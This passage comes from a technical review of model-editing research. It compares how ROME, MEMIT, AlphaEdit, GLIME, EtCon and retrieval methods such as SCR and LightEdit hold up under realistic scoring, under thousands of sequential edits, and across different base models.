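| Edited prompt, realistic scoring | 43.8 | 55.7 | 38.9 |
| Paraphrase, usual scoring | 79.2 | 40.5 | 77.9 |
| Paraphrase, realistic scoring | 40.0 | 28.3 | 35.1 |

On the edited prompt, realistic scoring lowers the result by 41 to 57 percentage points, depending on the test set. Under realistic scoring, results on QAEdit are 5 to 17 points lower than on the synthetic sets. Under the usual scoring, all three sets are within one point of each other, so it would not have shown any difference between real and synthetic facts.

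But GRACE and WISE distort these averages. Both score close to zero in most of the realistic tests, so the kind of fact can make little difference to their scores. The other four methods average 64.4% on zsRE, 77.9% on CounterFact and 56.4% on QAEdit under realistic scoring. For these methods, switching to realistic scoring lowers the average by 20 to 38 points, while switching to QAEdit lowers it by 8 points from zsRE and 22 from CounterFact. Scoring still matters more in general, but for these editors the choice of questions matters too.

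The 22-point gap reflects other differences between the datasets as well as the use of real facts. Even the two synthetic sets differ by almost 14 points. CounterFact edits complete an unfinished sentence, often with a single city or language, whereas QAEdit uses full questions on many subjects. Question format and answer length probably explain some of the gap.

### Edited models don't know when to stop

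Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B to see which part of the scoring mattered most. In the table of their results, each row keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more.

| Edits that succeed (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
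| Stop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Replace token match with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the answer end naturally | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

ROME loses 23 points at the last step, more than half of its total loss. FT-M, MEMIT and WISE also lose the most at this step. GRACE loses the most when the prompt changes, because the extra words shift the activations it matches.

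Without the instruction, the effect of truncation is even larger. ROME falls from 95.4% to 47.8% when the answer can run to its natural end, and FT-M falls from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models usually produce the right answer and then keep writing. One model kept repeating Röntgen's full name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the correct "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the usual test cuts off because it keeps only the first two words.

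The editing objectives are a likely explanation, since nothing in ROME's search for a value vector rewards the model for stopping after the new answer. But models trained only to continue text also tend to give overlong answers to bare questions, so the edit may not cause all of them. Yang and colleagues don't count how many failures were harmless repetition and how many were false statements. A better prompt or stopping rule could fix the repetition but not the false statements.

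### Real changes under realistic scoring

A later study, *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), compares facts more directly because it includes real changes. It made 3,000 edits from each of zsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a large collection of real facts from Wikidata. It used the Mirage study's realistic scoring on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without the question-answering context in the prompt.

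Their own method, CrispEdit, fine-tunes five feed-forward layers but blocks changes in directions that would noticeably worsen the model's predictions on general text. They compared it with AlphaEdit, the fast editor UltraEdit, and LocFT-BF. LocFT-BF, introduced in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), trains one carefully chosen location in the model by making repeated passes over all the edits.

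| Success on the edited prompt (%) | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, with context | 2.1 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| CrispEdit, with context | 80.5 | 79.4 | 77.0 |
| CrispEdit, without context | 57.4 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| AlphaEdit, with context | 70.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| AlphaEdit, without context | 48.1 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| LocFT-BF, with context | 69.5 | 61.1 | 50.4 |
| UltraEdit, with context | 20.0 | 18.1 | 59.2 |

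With context in the prompt, the methods do not consistently do worse on real facts than on synthetic ones, even under strict scoring. CrispEdit and AlphaEdit do almost equally well on both, LocFT-BF does worse on real facts, and UltraEdit scores about 40 points higher on them. The unedited model already knows slightly more of the real facts, which come from WikiBigEdit, but this can't explain such a large difference for UltraEdit.

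For some methods, the prompt affects the score more than the facts do. Removing the context lowers CrispEdit's score by 23 to 49 points, while AlphaEdit's score on WikiBigEdit hardly changes. A single reliability figure therefore means little unless the paper also gives the prompt.

AlphaEdit's edits did more damage to the model's other knowledge than CrispEdit's did. After the zsRE edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.5% to 52.7% with AlphaEdit but stayed at 69.5% with CrispEdit.

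### A thousand edits in a row

In their final experiment, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three models had answered incorrectly. They applied the edits one after another and tested the models after the last edit. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

| After 1,000 edits (%) | Success, usual scoring | Success, realistic scoring | Locality, realistic scoring |
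|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 68.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| GRACE | 38.5 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues state that the methods other than FT-M average 9.3%, but their own results show that this average includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 2.8%.

Sequential editing, not scoring, caused the collapse of ROME and MEMIT. The usual scoring gave them between 85% and 99% for single edits on the same kind of question, but they fail under that scoring too when edits are made in sequence. For FT-M, the result depends on the scoring. After 1,000 edits, it looks almost perfect under the usual scoring, but under realistic scoring it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly and changes most unrelated answers.

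MEND's zeros have a simple explanation: its auxiliary networks fit only the original model, which the first few edits have already changed.

Grouping the edits into batches helped MEMIT but hurt FT-M. On Llama-3, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. No combination of method and batch size reached a 30% success rate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as later batches arrived, which shows that MEMIT was losing old edits. Later batches also started with lower success rates, so MEMIT was getting worse at making new edits.

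### What a judge can miss

Realistic scoring depends on the language model that judges the answers, so the judge's weaknesses matter too. The simplest alternative is to require an exact match with the correct answer, but this rejects synonyms and harmless differences in format. A language model judge can accept "the USA" when the correct answer is "the United States".

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) raises two objections to judges. Most answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, and comparing a long response with such a short target can bias the verdict. A judge also evaluates only the text, so its verdict doesn't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model or only masks it.

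Some edited models begin an answer with the edited fact, then retract it and answer from their original knowledge. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) includes one such response, which the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0 out of 5 for factuality. A test that stopped after the first few words would have missed the retraction. Full responses are better evidence than truncated ones, though they still show only what the model happens to write.

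Another way to look for hidden conflict is to give the edited model a different task. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) joins each question and its new answer into a statement and asks the model to fact-check it. The paper concludes from the results that editing methods force the model to give the new answer without relying enough on what the input means.

Researchers have also started to drop teacher forcing from their comparisons. Ren and colleagues had every model generate its own answer, with a limit of 50 tokens for ordinary instruction-following models and 1,024 for reasoning models. A very short limit can bring back the truncation problem.

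### Locality scores have a similar problem

Many papers score locality as accuracy on unrelated questions, which makes sense only if the model already gave the dataset's answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, and its answers matched the dataset's for only 33% of them.

Teacher forcing hides this mismatch. The model's token match was 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. The score partly measures how predictable the rest of an answer is from its beginning, which the scorer supplies. After the word "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question.

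To find out whether locality scores respond to real damage, Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits at once and varied $\lambda$, the weight that protects old associations, from 150 to 1.5 million. They compared the usual scores with a measure that needs no correct answers. For each unrelated question $q$, let $S_k(q)$ be the model's $k$ most likely next tokens before the edits and $S_k^*(q)$ the same set afterwards. The measure is the share of tokens that stay in the set:

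$$\frac{|S_k(q) \cap S_k^*(q)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of questions for which the most likely first token stays the same. On zsRE, it fell from 82.6% with the strongest protection to 29.4% with the weakest, while the usual token match rose slightly, from 39.4% to 42.9%. Both token-match figures are above the unedited model's 38.5%, so the usual measure showed no harm even when edits changed the most likely first token for about 70% of questions.

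The usual scores also rank methods inconsistently across datasets. For ten editors, the rankings on zsRE and CounterFact had an average correlation of 0.10 with the usual scores and 0.82 with the new measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The new measures also separate methods that otherwise look alike. On zsRE, AlphaEdit had a slightly higher token match than MEMIT (45.3% and 43.3%), but it preserved the first token for 32.6% of the questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

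The new measures are also flawed, because they cover only the start of the response. A model that switches from "The" to "It" may still give the same answer, so 29.4% probably overstates the damage.

The mismatch with the dataset's answers probably doesn't affect the Mirage study. QAEdit takes its locality questions from zsRE, but GRACE scores exactly 100% on them. That score would be almost impossible if the models had to match the dataset's answers, so Yang and colleagues evidently compared each edited model's responses with those it gave before editing.

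### Do newer methods close the gap?

Two methods from 2026 train the model to write good answers as well as to store new facts. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, call theirs GLIME. For each edit, it combines three training goals:

1. Make the new answer more likely.
2. Prefer a good response over a worse one for an unrelated request, which helps the model keep writing normally.
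3. Practise a few earlier edits again, so that the model doesn't forget them.

GLIME also removes the part of each weight update that points in directions recent edits have used. The preference goal was important for using the new facts. Without it, GLIME still produced the new answer for 82.6% of edits, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%.

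Jung and colleagues tested GLIME on sequences of synthetic edits from MQuAKE. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME scored 93.7% with teacher forcing and 83.0% when the model generated its own answer. AlphaEdit fell from 91.2% to 60.4% on the same edits. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit fell from 98.6% to 20.1% and GLIME from 95.8% to 77.2%. The prompt also changed from an unfinished sentence to a question in chat format, so the switch to generation isn't the only cause of these drops.

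The scores for generated responses are still lenient, because Jung and colleagues limited each response to 16 tokens and counted it as correct if it contained the new answer anywhere. After an edit that made the film director Frank R. Strayer a Canadian citizen, a model edited with WISE wrote "Canada" over and over, which would pass this test. It also wrote "Canada" when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. GLIME's score fell from 83.0% to 77.5% when GPT-4o judged the responses instead. GLIME's score thus drops about 16 points between the easiest and the strictest scoring. That is far less than the drop for most older methods in the Mirage study, but GLIME was tested here only on synthetic facts and short responses.

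*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test on QAEdit. The method first fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers on each new fact, limiting how much any one edit can change the model. The training text contains a chain of reasoning written by the model, followed by the new answer. In the second stage, the model writes eight complete responses to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Most of the reward is for a correct final answer, with smaller parts for format, leaving out extra material and avoiding self-contradiction.

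Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and had GPT-4.1 judge full responses. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded on the edited prompt.

| Model and method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unedited | 4.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FT-M | 5.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EtCon | 69.4 | 59.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.7 |
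| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FT-M | 16.6 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EtCon | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 |

EtCon does about as well on the real questions in QAEdit as on synthetic edits, and on Qwen it does better, though the unedited models also start a little higher on QAEdit. Its success rate under paraphrase on QAEdit is about 63% for both models. Locality on Qwen is low, at 32.3%, but the unedited model scores only 36.2%. On Llama-3 the loss is larger, from 44.3% to 33.6%.

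This test is somewhat easier than the Mirage study's. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, and the judge looks for a clearly marked final answer, which EtCon's rewards trained the model to give. But FT-M scores 34.1% on Llama-3 here, against 22.9% in the Mirage study, so the easier test can explain only a small part of EtCon's lead.

The second stage also helps explain why older editing methods failed. When Li and colleagues added it to FT-M on Llama-3, success on zsRE rose from 16.6% to 62.9%. It raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so FT-M must have stored many facts that the model rarely expressed properly.

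The rewards have to be chosen carefully. Without the penalty for extra material, some models gave both the old and new answers, and success on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 56.1%. Without the reward for consistency, it fell to 51.6%. In one case, the target answer for the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship was the United States. The model still had the old fact, so it reasoned that he was Portuguese, answered the United States and immediately added a correction saying Portugal.

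EtCon is also slower than a plain edit. The first stage takes about six seconds per fact, and the second needs roughly an hour on eight H800 graphics cards to approach its best reward, so the method would suit scheduled updates better than urgent corrections. The new facts remain hard to use in further reasoning, with portability on zsRE at 26.2% for Llama-3 and 24.3% for Qwen. After 3,000 sequential edits, success on zsRE with Llama-3 fell from 73.5% to 58.2%.

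## What happens when real updates arrive by the thousand?

Few of the tests so far used more than 3,000 edits, but many more recorded facts than that can change in a month. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared successive copies of Wikidata and found more than 100,000 usable changes in each of April and May 2024. They turned five months of such changes into a test set, WikiBigEdit, and the weight editors they tried on it failed almost immediately.

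### Half a million questions in eight steps

A program compares each new copy of Wikidata with the previous one and keeps the triples that are new or have a new object. It drops names in non-Roman script, names longer than five words, and subject-relation pairs with several objects. GPT-3.5 then writes a question and answer for each remaining triple. The first version of the dataset has 506,035 questions in eight steps from February to July 2024, with between 26,790 and 121,754 questions per step.

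After each step, the researchers asked the updated model five kinds of question:

- the edited questions themselves;
- paraphrases;
- the same questions in the voice of a character, such as a pirate, a detective or a caveman;
- two-step questions that combine two of the new facts;
- locality questions about similar subjects with different answers.

The program finds changes in the database, and some of these don't reflect changes in the world. The questions include who was the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and which continent Krasnodar is part of. Someone may have added such facts to Wikidata in 2024, or corrected an old mistake. Only 10,409 of the questions, about 2%, come with a date, and many of those dates are earlier than the step in which the fact appears. WikiBigEdit therefore tests whether editors can handle a very large number of real facts, but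 it is a much weaker test of whether they can replace answers that used to be right.

The accuracy figures also look inflated. Five unedited models scored between 41% and 50% on the questions, but Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved. In Ikram and colleagues' stricter test, an unedited Llama-3 model answered only 9.3% of a WikiBigEdit sample correctly. The higher figures probably include partial credit for matching tokens, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how many answers were correct.

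### Weight editors fail within a few hundred edits

On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of ROME, R-ROME (its corrected version) and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within about 250 edits. At the pace of the first step, 250 changes arrive in under five hours.

WISE, which trains a separate set of weights, lasted longer. It performed about as well as retrieval for the first few hundred edits, then declined steadily, and by 10,000 edits it was back at the level of the unedited model. The same happened on Llama-3 and Mistral. This failure is much milder than a collapse because the model still works, but it no longer reflects the updates.

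MEMIT's early collapse seems to contradict the results of its inventors, who successfully made 10,000 edits in a single batch. Thede and colleagues therefore varied the batch size. With batches of 1, 1,000 or 5,000 edits, the first batch succeeded but the model collapsed during later ones. With all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model did not collapse, but it answered the edited questions less accurately than before any editing. MEMIT's inventors had edited GPT-J with facts from zsRE and CounterFact, so differences in the model, the facts or the settings could explain the conflicting results.

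The collapse itself is not peculiar to WikiBigEdit, since ROME and MEMIT also scored almost zero after 1,000 sequential edits in the Mirage study.

### Retrieval and merged fine-tuning do better

Thede and colleagues compared the editors with two general-purpose alternatives. The first is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which stores every question and answer outside the model. For each new question, the system finds the two most similar stored questions and adds them to the prompt with their answers.

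The second is LoRA, trained for ten passes over each step's questions. In one version the training simply continues from step to step. In the other, the researchers merge the weights after each step, moving only a quarter of the way from the old weights to the newly trained ones:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = w_{\text{base}} + 0.25\,(w_{\text{adapted}} - w_{\text{base}}).$$

The table gives accuracy on the edited questions in percent, averaged over the eight steps.

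| Model | Unedited | RAG | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.9 | 96.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9 | 99.2 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.8 | 99.3 | 29.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.6 | 95.1 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| xGen-7B | 40.8 | 96.0 | 51.5 | 62.4 |

RAG's scores here are not very impressive, because its memory already contains the exact test question next to the answer. The other kinds of question are more informative. The scores are averages over the five models.

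| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | RAG | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 43.3 | 84.3 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Questions in character | 37.7 | 72.6 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Two-step questions | 40.1 | 48.6 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| Locality questions | 45.0 | 54.1 | 37.7 | 55.7 |

RAG is still far ahead on paraphrases. Thede and colleagues also give a lower figure of 78.6%, which may describe the end of the sequence, when the memory is fullest. RAG keeps every stored fact, but it gets worse as updates arrive because a rephrased question is more likely to retrieve the wrong entries when there are half a million to search.

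Retrieval handles two-step questions poorly. Suppose the memory contains the facts that the podcast was named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the product that gave the podcast its name never mentions the iPod, so little in it matches the second fact. The search found the first fact in fewer than half of cases, the second even less often, and both in only 10%. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did about as well as with only the first. Retrieving more entries helped somewhat, but retrieving a hundred took three times as much computation as retrieving one.

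Of the two fine-tuning versions, plain LoRA was better at first, but merging overtook it after roughly 100,000 edits, near the end of the third step, and stayed ahead. By the end, plain LoRA had fallen to or below the level of the unedited models, and Mistral's scores varied so much from step to step that the training must have badly damaged the model at some point. Merging changes the weights less but loses some accuracy on each new batch. When the researchers moved the weights halfway instead of a quarter of the way, the models learned more at first and forgot more later.

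Locality could rise, even though an edit should leave the answers to locality questions unchanged, because the researchers drew some of those questions from the changed facts. The score is evidently accuracy, so a model can improve by learning those facts.

Merging raised accuracy on the edited questions by 13 to 22 points over the unedited models. That is a modest gain for half a million updates, but none of the four editors produced a comparable one, and unlike RAG, merging adds almost no computation when the model answers.

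### Why do edits accumulate damage?

Ren and colleagues tracked the decline more closely on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used edits from zsRE and had a language model judge freely generated answers. The table shows the percentage of edits Llama still reproduced after a given number of sequential edits.

| Edits | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
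| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT hardly declines for 500 edits and then fails completely, so whatever goes wrong can build up without showing in the scores.

Their explanation starts from the hidden states, the vectors a model passes from layer to layer. These vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. One can measure this by subtracting the average from one layer's hidden states for $n$ sample texts, collecting the results in a matrix, and taking its singular value decomposition. This splits the variation into perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The hidden states typically differ from their average by $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ along $u_k$.

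An edit shifts the hidden state by some vector $\Delta h$, and the part of the shift along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^{T}\Delta h$. Dividing this by the typical size gives the relative change:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose the hidden states have a typical size of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts them by 0.1 along both. The relative change is 0.01 in the first direction, which is negligible. In the second it is 10, so the new value is far outside the range that later layers received during training. The shift is a thousand times larger in relative terms in the second direction because $\sigma_k$ is in the denominator.

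Ren and colleagues use the term "dimensional collapse" for the very uneven spread of singular values. In layer 30 of this model, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is about 0.00004. If every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, the relative change after $T$ edits is about $T$ times the change from one edit. In their account, the distortion eventually spreads through the later layers and affects answers unrelated to the edits.

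The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for $R_k$ as the cause is weaker than the formula suggests. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in the layers reported, yet about 80% of those single edits succeeded and the models kept working. By contrast, a single MEND edit pushed at most 0.34% of directions above 1, yet MEND was the first method to fail.

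Some of the measurements are also strange. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all have an average shift of 9.00 in layer 30 and a maximum of 23.10. Three different methods are unlikely to produce identical shifts, so part of what was measured may not come from the edits. The smallest singular values are also so small relative to the largest that they could be rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic.

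Ren and colleagues also checked whether performance falls as $R_k$ rises, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between $R_k$ and reliability was −0.96 with MEMIT, −0.86 with ROME and −0.77 with WISE. With AlphaEdit it was only −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that AlphaEdit's null-space constraint keeps its changes away from existing knowledge.

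The strong correlations between $R_k$ and performance are less informative than they look. The reported p-values imply only nine points per method, each taken at a different number of edits. As edits accumulate, $R_k$ rises and performance falls, so anything else that grows with them, including the number of edits itself, would correlate with failure about as strongly. A better test would compare models that have had the same number of edits but have different values of $R_k$.

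The theory is also idealized. It assumes that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation and that the directions $u_k$ stay fixed, and its worst case assumes that all the shifts add up in the same direction. If the shifts were randomly positive or negative, a thousand edits would multiply the relative change by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) instead of 1,000.

The directions do shift with ROME. The alignment between the ten strongest directions before and after editing, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. Reliability fell from 73% to 2% over the same range. With AlphaEdit, the alignment was still 0.96 at the end. These results seem better evidence than the $R_k$ values that editing breaks the model's internal geometry, but they don't establish whether the loss of alignment causes the loss of reliability or the reverse. Ren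 and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

### AlphaEdit against a simple retrieval method

Among the methods that changed the model's own weights, only AlphaEdit still reproduced most of its edits at the end. Ren and colleagues compared it with SCR (selective contextual reasoning), a method from *Knowledge Updating?*. SCR needs no training. It searches a store of texts for the ones most similar to the question, then uses the language model to check whether they are relevant. If they are, the model answers with the texts in its prompt. Otherwise it answers as usual.

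These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the zsRE edits, in percent.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME and MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

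Locality is also scored as plain accuracy, and the unedited model gets only 14.3%, so AlphaEdit's 8.4% is a smaller drop than it first appears. A separate check compared the wording of unrelated answers before and after sequential editing. AlphaEdit left 1.3% of them exactly the same, compared with 46% for SCR and 100% for GRACE. Answers can change in wording but keep their meaning, so the real damage is somewhere between what these two measures show.

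The methods differ most clearly in portability, which measures whether a model can use a new fact in an inference. A model edited with AlphaEdit can usually repeat the fact but rarely uses it this way, whereas a model with SCR does so almost half the time. On the counterfactual Wikidata set, AlphaEdit's reliability dropped to 30.5%, while SCR's was 88.2%.

Neither set consists of dated real changes, so this comparison provides no direct evidence about outdated facts. The comparison also isn't entirely neutral, since three of the researchers had earlier designed SCR. But Thede and colleagues found a similar advantage on real facts using their own simple version of retrieval.

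SCR's reliability also fell as it stored more facts, from 97% with 10 to 95% with 100 and 84.8% with 1,000. Adding SCR to a model already edited with AlphaEdit raised the model's reliability from 69.5% to 81.9% and its portability from 8.6% to 26.8%. But SCR did better on the unedited model, especially on portability, which reached 46.4%. AlphaEdit's weight changes had probably made the model worse at using facts in its prompt.

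### The case for editing the weights

The main argument for weight editing is that the edited model answers as fast as before, while RAG roughly doubled the processing time in Thede and colleagues' tests. A rough comparison is possible from Ren and colleagues' timings. An AlphaEdit edit takes 14.07 seconds, so 1,000 edits take about 14,070 seconds. SCR stores a fact in practically no time, but with 1,000 facts in memory it takes 1.75 seconds per answer instead of 0.83. That extra 0.92 seconds per answer would add up to the time for 1,000 edits after about 15,000 questions, which a popular service would receive very quickly.

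Not all weight editors ruin a model's other abilities. On five mathematics benchmarks, a reasoning model averaged 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, but it scored zero after 100 ROME edits. AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model, but where it does, it is a much stronger weight-editing method than those Thede and colleagues tested on WikiBigEdit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues offer a more fundamental reply, arguing that sequential editing fails because of how the usual methods add up their updates. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits, but batch editing still worked at 10,000. So they designed a sequential method that always produces the same weights as one large batch.

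The idea is easiest to see with two running sums. With $W_0$ for the original weights, $k_i$ for the key of edit $i$, and $r_i$ for the difference between the value it needs and the one $W_0$ returns, the weights after $j$ edits are

$$W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = \lambda_2K_0K_0^{T} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^{T}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^{T}.$$

A new edit adds one term to each sum, so the method doesn't have to store the earlier edits separately. Ordinary sequential MEMIT computes each change as if there had been no earlier edits and adds it to the weights. AlphaEdit takes the earlier keys into account, but it still adds each change to the already edited weights.

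A toy version with a single weight shows the difference. In it, every key, every residual and the term for old knowledge equal 1. Keeping the residual at 1 makes this a worst case, because in practice it would shrink as the weight approached its target.

- MEMIT's rule adds $1/2$ at every edit, so after 1,000 edits the weight has moved by 500.
- A rule that remembers earlier keys, as AlphaEdit's does, adds $1/(i+1)$ at edit $i$. The total grows like a logarithm and reaches about 6.5.
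- The batch-equivalent rule gives $t/(t+1)$ after $t$ edits, which never exceeds 1.

Liu, Liu and colleagues prove the same pattern for full weight matrices. The upper limit on the weights' size grows linearly for MEMIT, grows logarithmically for methods that remember earlier edits, and stays constant for their own method. These are worst-case limits, and small weights don't guarantee correct answers. Rounding errors can also build up over a long sequence, so the match with batch editing is exact only in theory.

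But matching batch editing is only useful if batch editing works. It worked on CounterFact, but when Thede and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 10,000 real facts into Llama-2 in one batch, the model ended up below its starting accuracy. The new method would give the same result with the same settings. CrispEdit had a more encouraging result on WikiBigEdit, reaching 77% under strict scoring, but with only 3,000 edits, or 0.6% of the full set.

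Retrieval methods have improved as well. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, introduced LightEdit, which leaves the weights alone. It retrieves stored facts, and a small trained classifier discards the irrelevant ones. If any remain, LightEdit puts them in the prompt and also makes the old answer less likely. For the first token $x_1$ of the answer, it uses the adjusted score

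$$\log p'(x_1) = \ell_{\text{new}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}$ is the log probability with the new facts in the prompt, $\ell_{\text{prior}}$ reflects how strongly the model favours the old answer without them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In their example, this stops a model from answering "Illinois Institute of Technology" when the edited fact says "University of Michigan".

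On zsRE, LightEdit answered 94.8% of paraphrases correctly and kept 99.7% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 57.3% and 37.9% for AlphaEdit. LightEdit scored slightly higher still on Cohen and colleagues' set of ripple-effect questions, while RECIPE, an earlier retrieval method, fell from 91.6% on zsRE paraphrases to 50.5% on that set. LightEdit's classifier needs only a short round of training, much less than RECIPE needs. But LightEdit still has to search its memory and run the classifier for every question, so like other retrieval methods it needs computation that weight editing avoids.

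## How much does the result depend on which model is edited?

An editing method that works on one model can score zero on another, even when the same researchers run the same code on both. The differences between models are moderate for single edits with ROME and MEMIT, but become very large once edits accumulate. These differences are easy to overestimate, because studies that disagree about a model usually also use different settings and scoring.

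### Single edits on three models

In the Mirage study, Yang and colleagues edited three models with the same toolkit and the same 10,000 zsRE questions. The table gives the percentage of single edits that succeeded under their realistic scoring.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74.1 | 60.8 | 82.0 |
| MEMIT | 68.5 | 70.7 | 80.3 |
| FT-M | 56.2 | 44.1 | 70.6 |
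| MEND | 28.8 | 71.9 | does not run |

ROME's scores differ by up to 21 points between models, and MEMIT's by up to 12. On CounterFact, ROME's three scores are within about four points of each other, so the gap between models also depends on the questions. MEND's 43-point gap is harder to interpret, because one training run of its auxiliary networks may have gone better than the other.

A model with a higher edit success rate can also lose more of its unrelated answers. With FT-M on CounterFact, Llama-3 had the highest success rate of the three models, at 91.6%, but kept only 13.8% of its unrelated answers after a single edit. Mistral had the lowest success rate, at 73.3%, but kept 76.0% of its unrelated answers.

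Which model is easier to edit depends on the method. Ren and colleagues made single zsRE edits on two larger models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. WISE succeeded on 31.4% of the edits with Llama-2-13B and 5.4% with Qwen3-14B, and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, succeeded on 58.8% and 22.8%. ROME and GRACE each did about ten points better on Qwen3-14B than on Llama-2-13B.

### AlphaEdit in sequence: one model out of three

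AlphaEdit kept working through the full zsRE sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. To test whether the settings caused the failures, Ren and colleagues went back to AlphaEdit's original code and varied the L2 coefficient, the weight on the term that keeps each change small. They used MEMIT's values for the settings the two methods share and fixed the null-space threshold at 0.02. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded on the edited prompt.

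| Model | L2 | zsRE, single | zsRE, sequential | WikiData-counterfact, single | WikiData-counterfact, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 86.6 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 51.2 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
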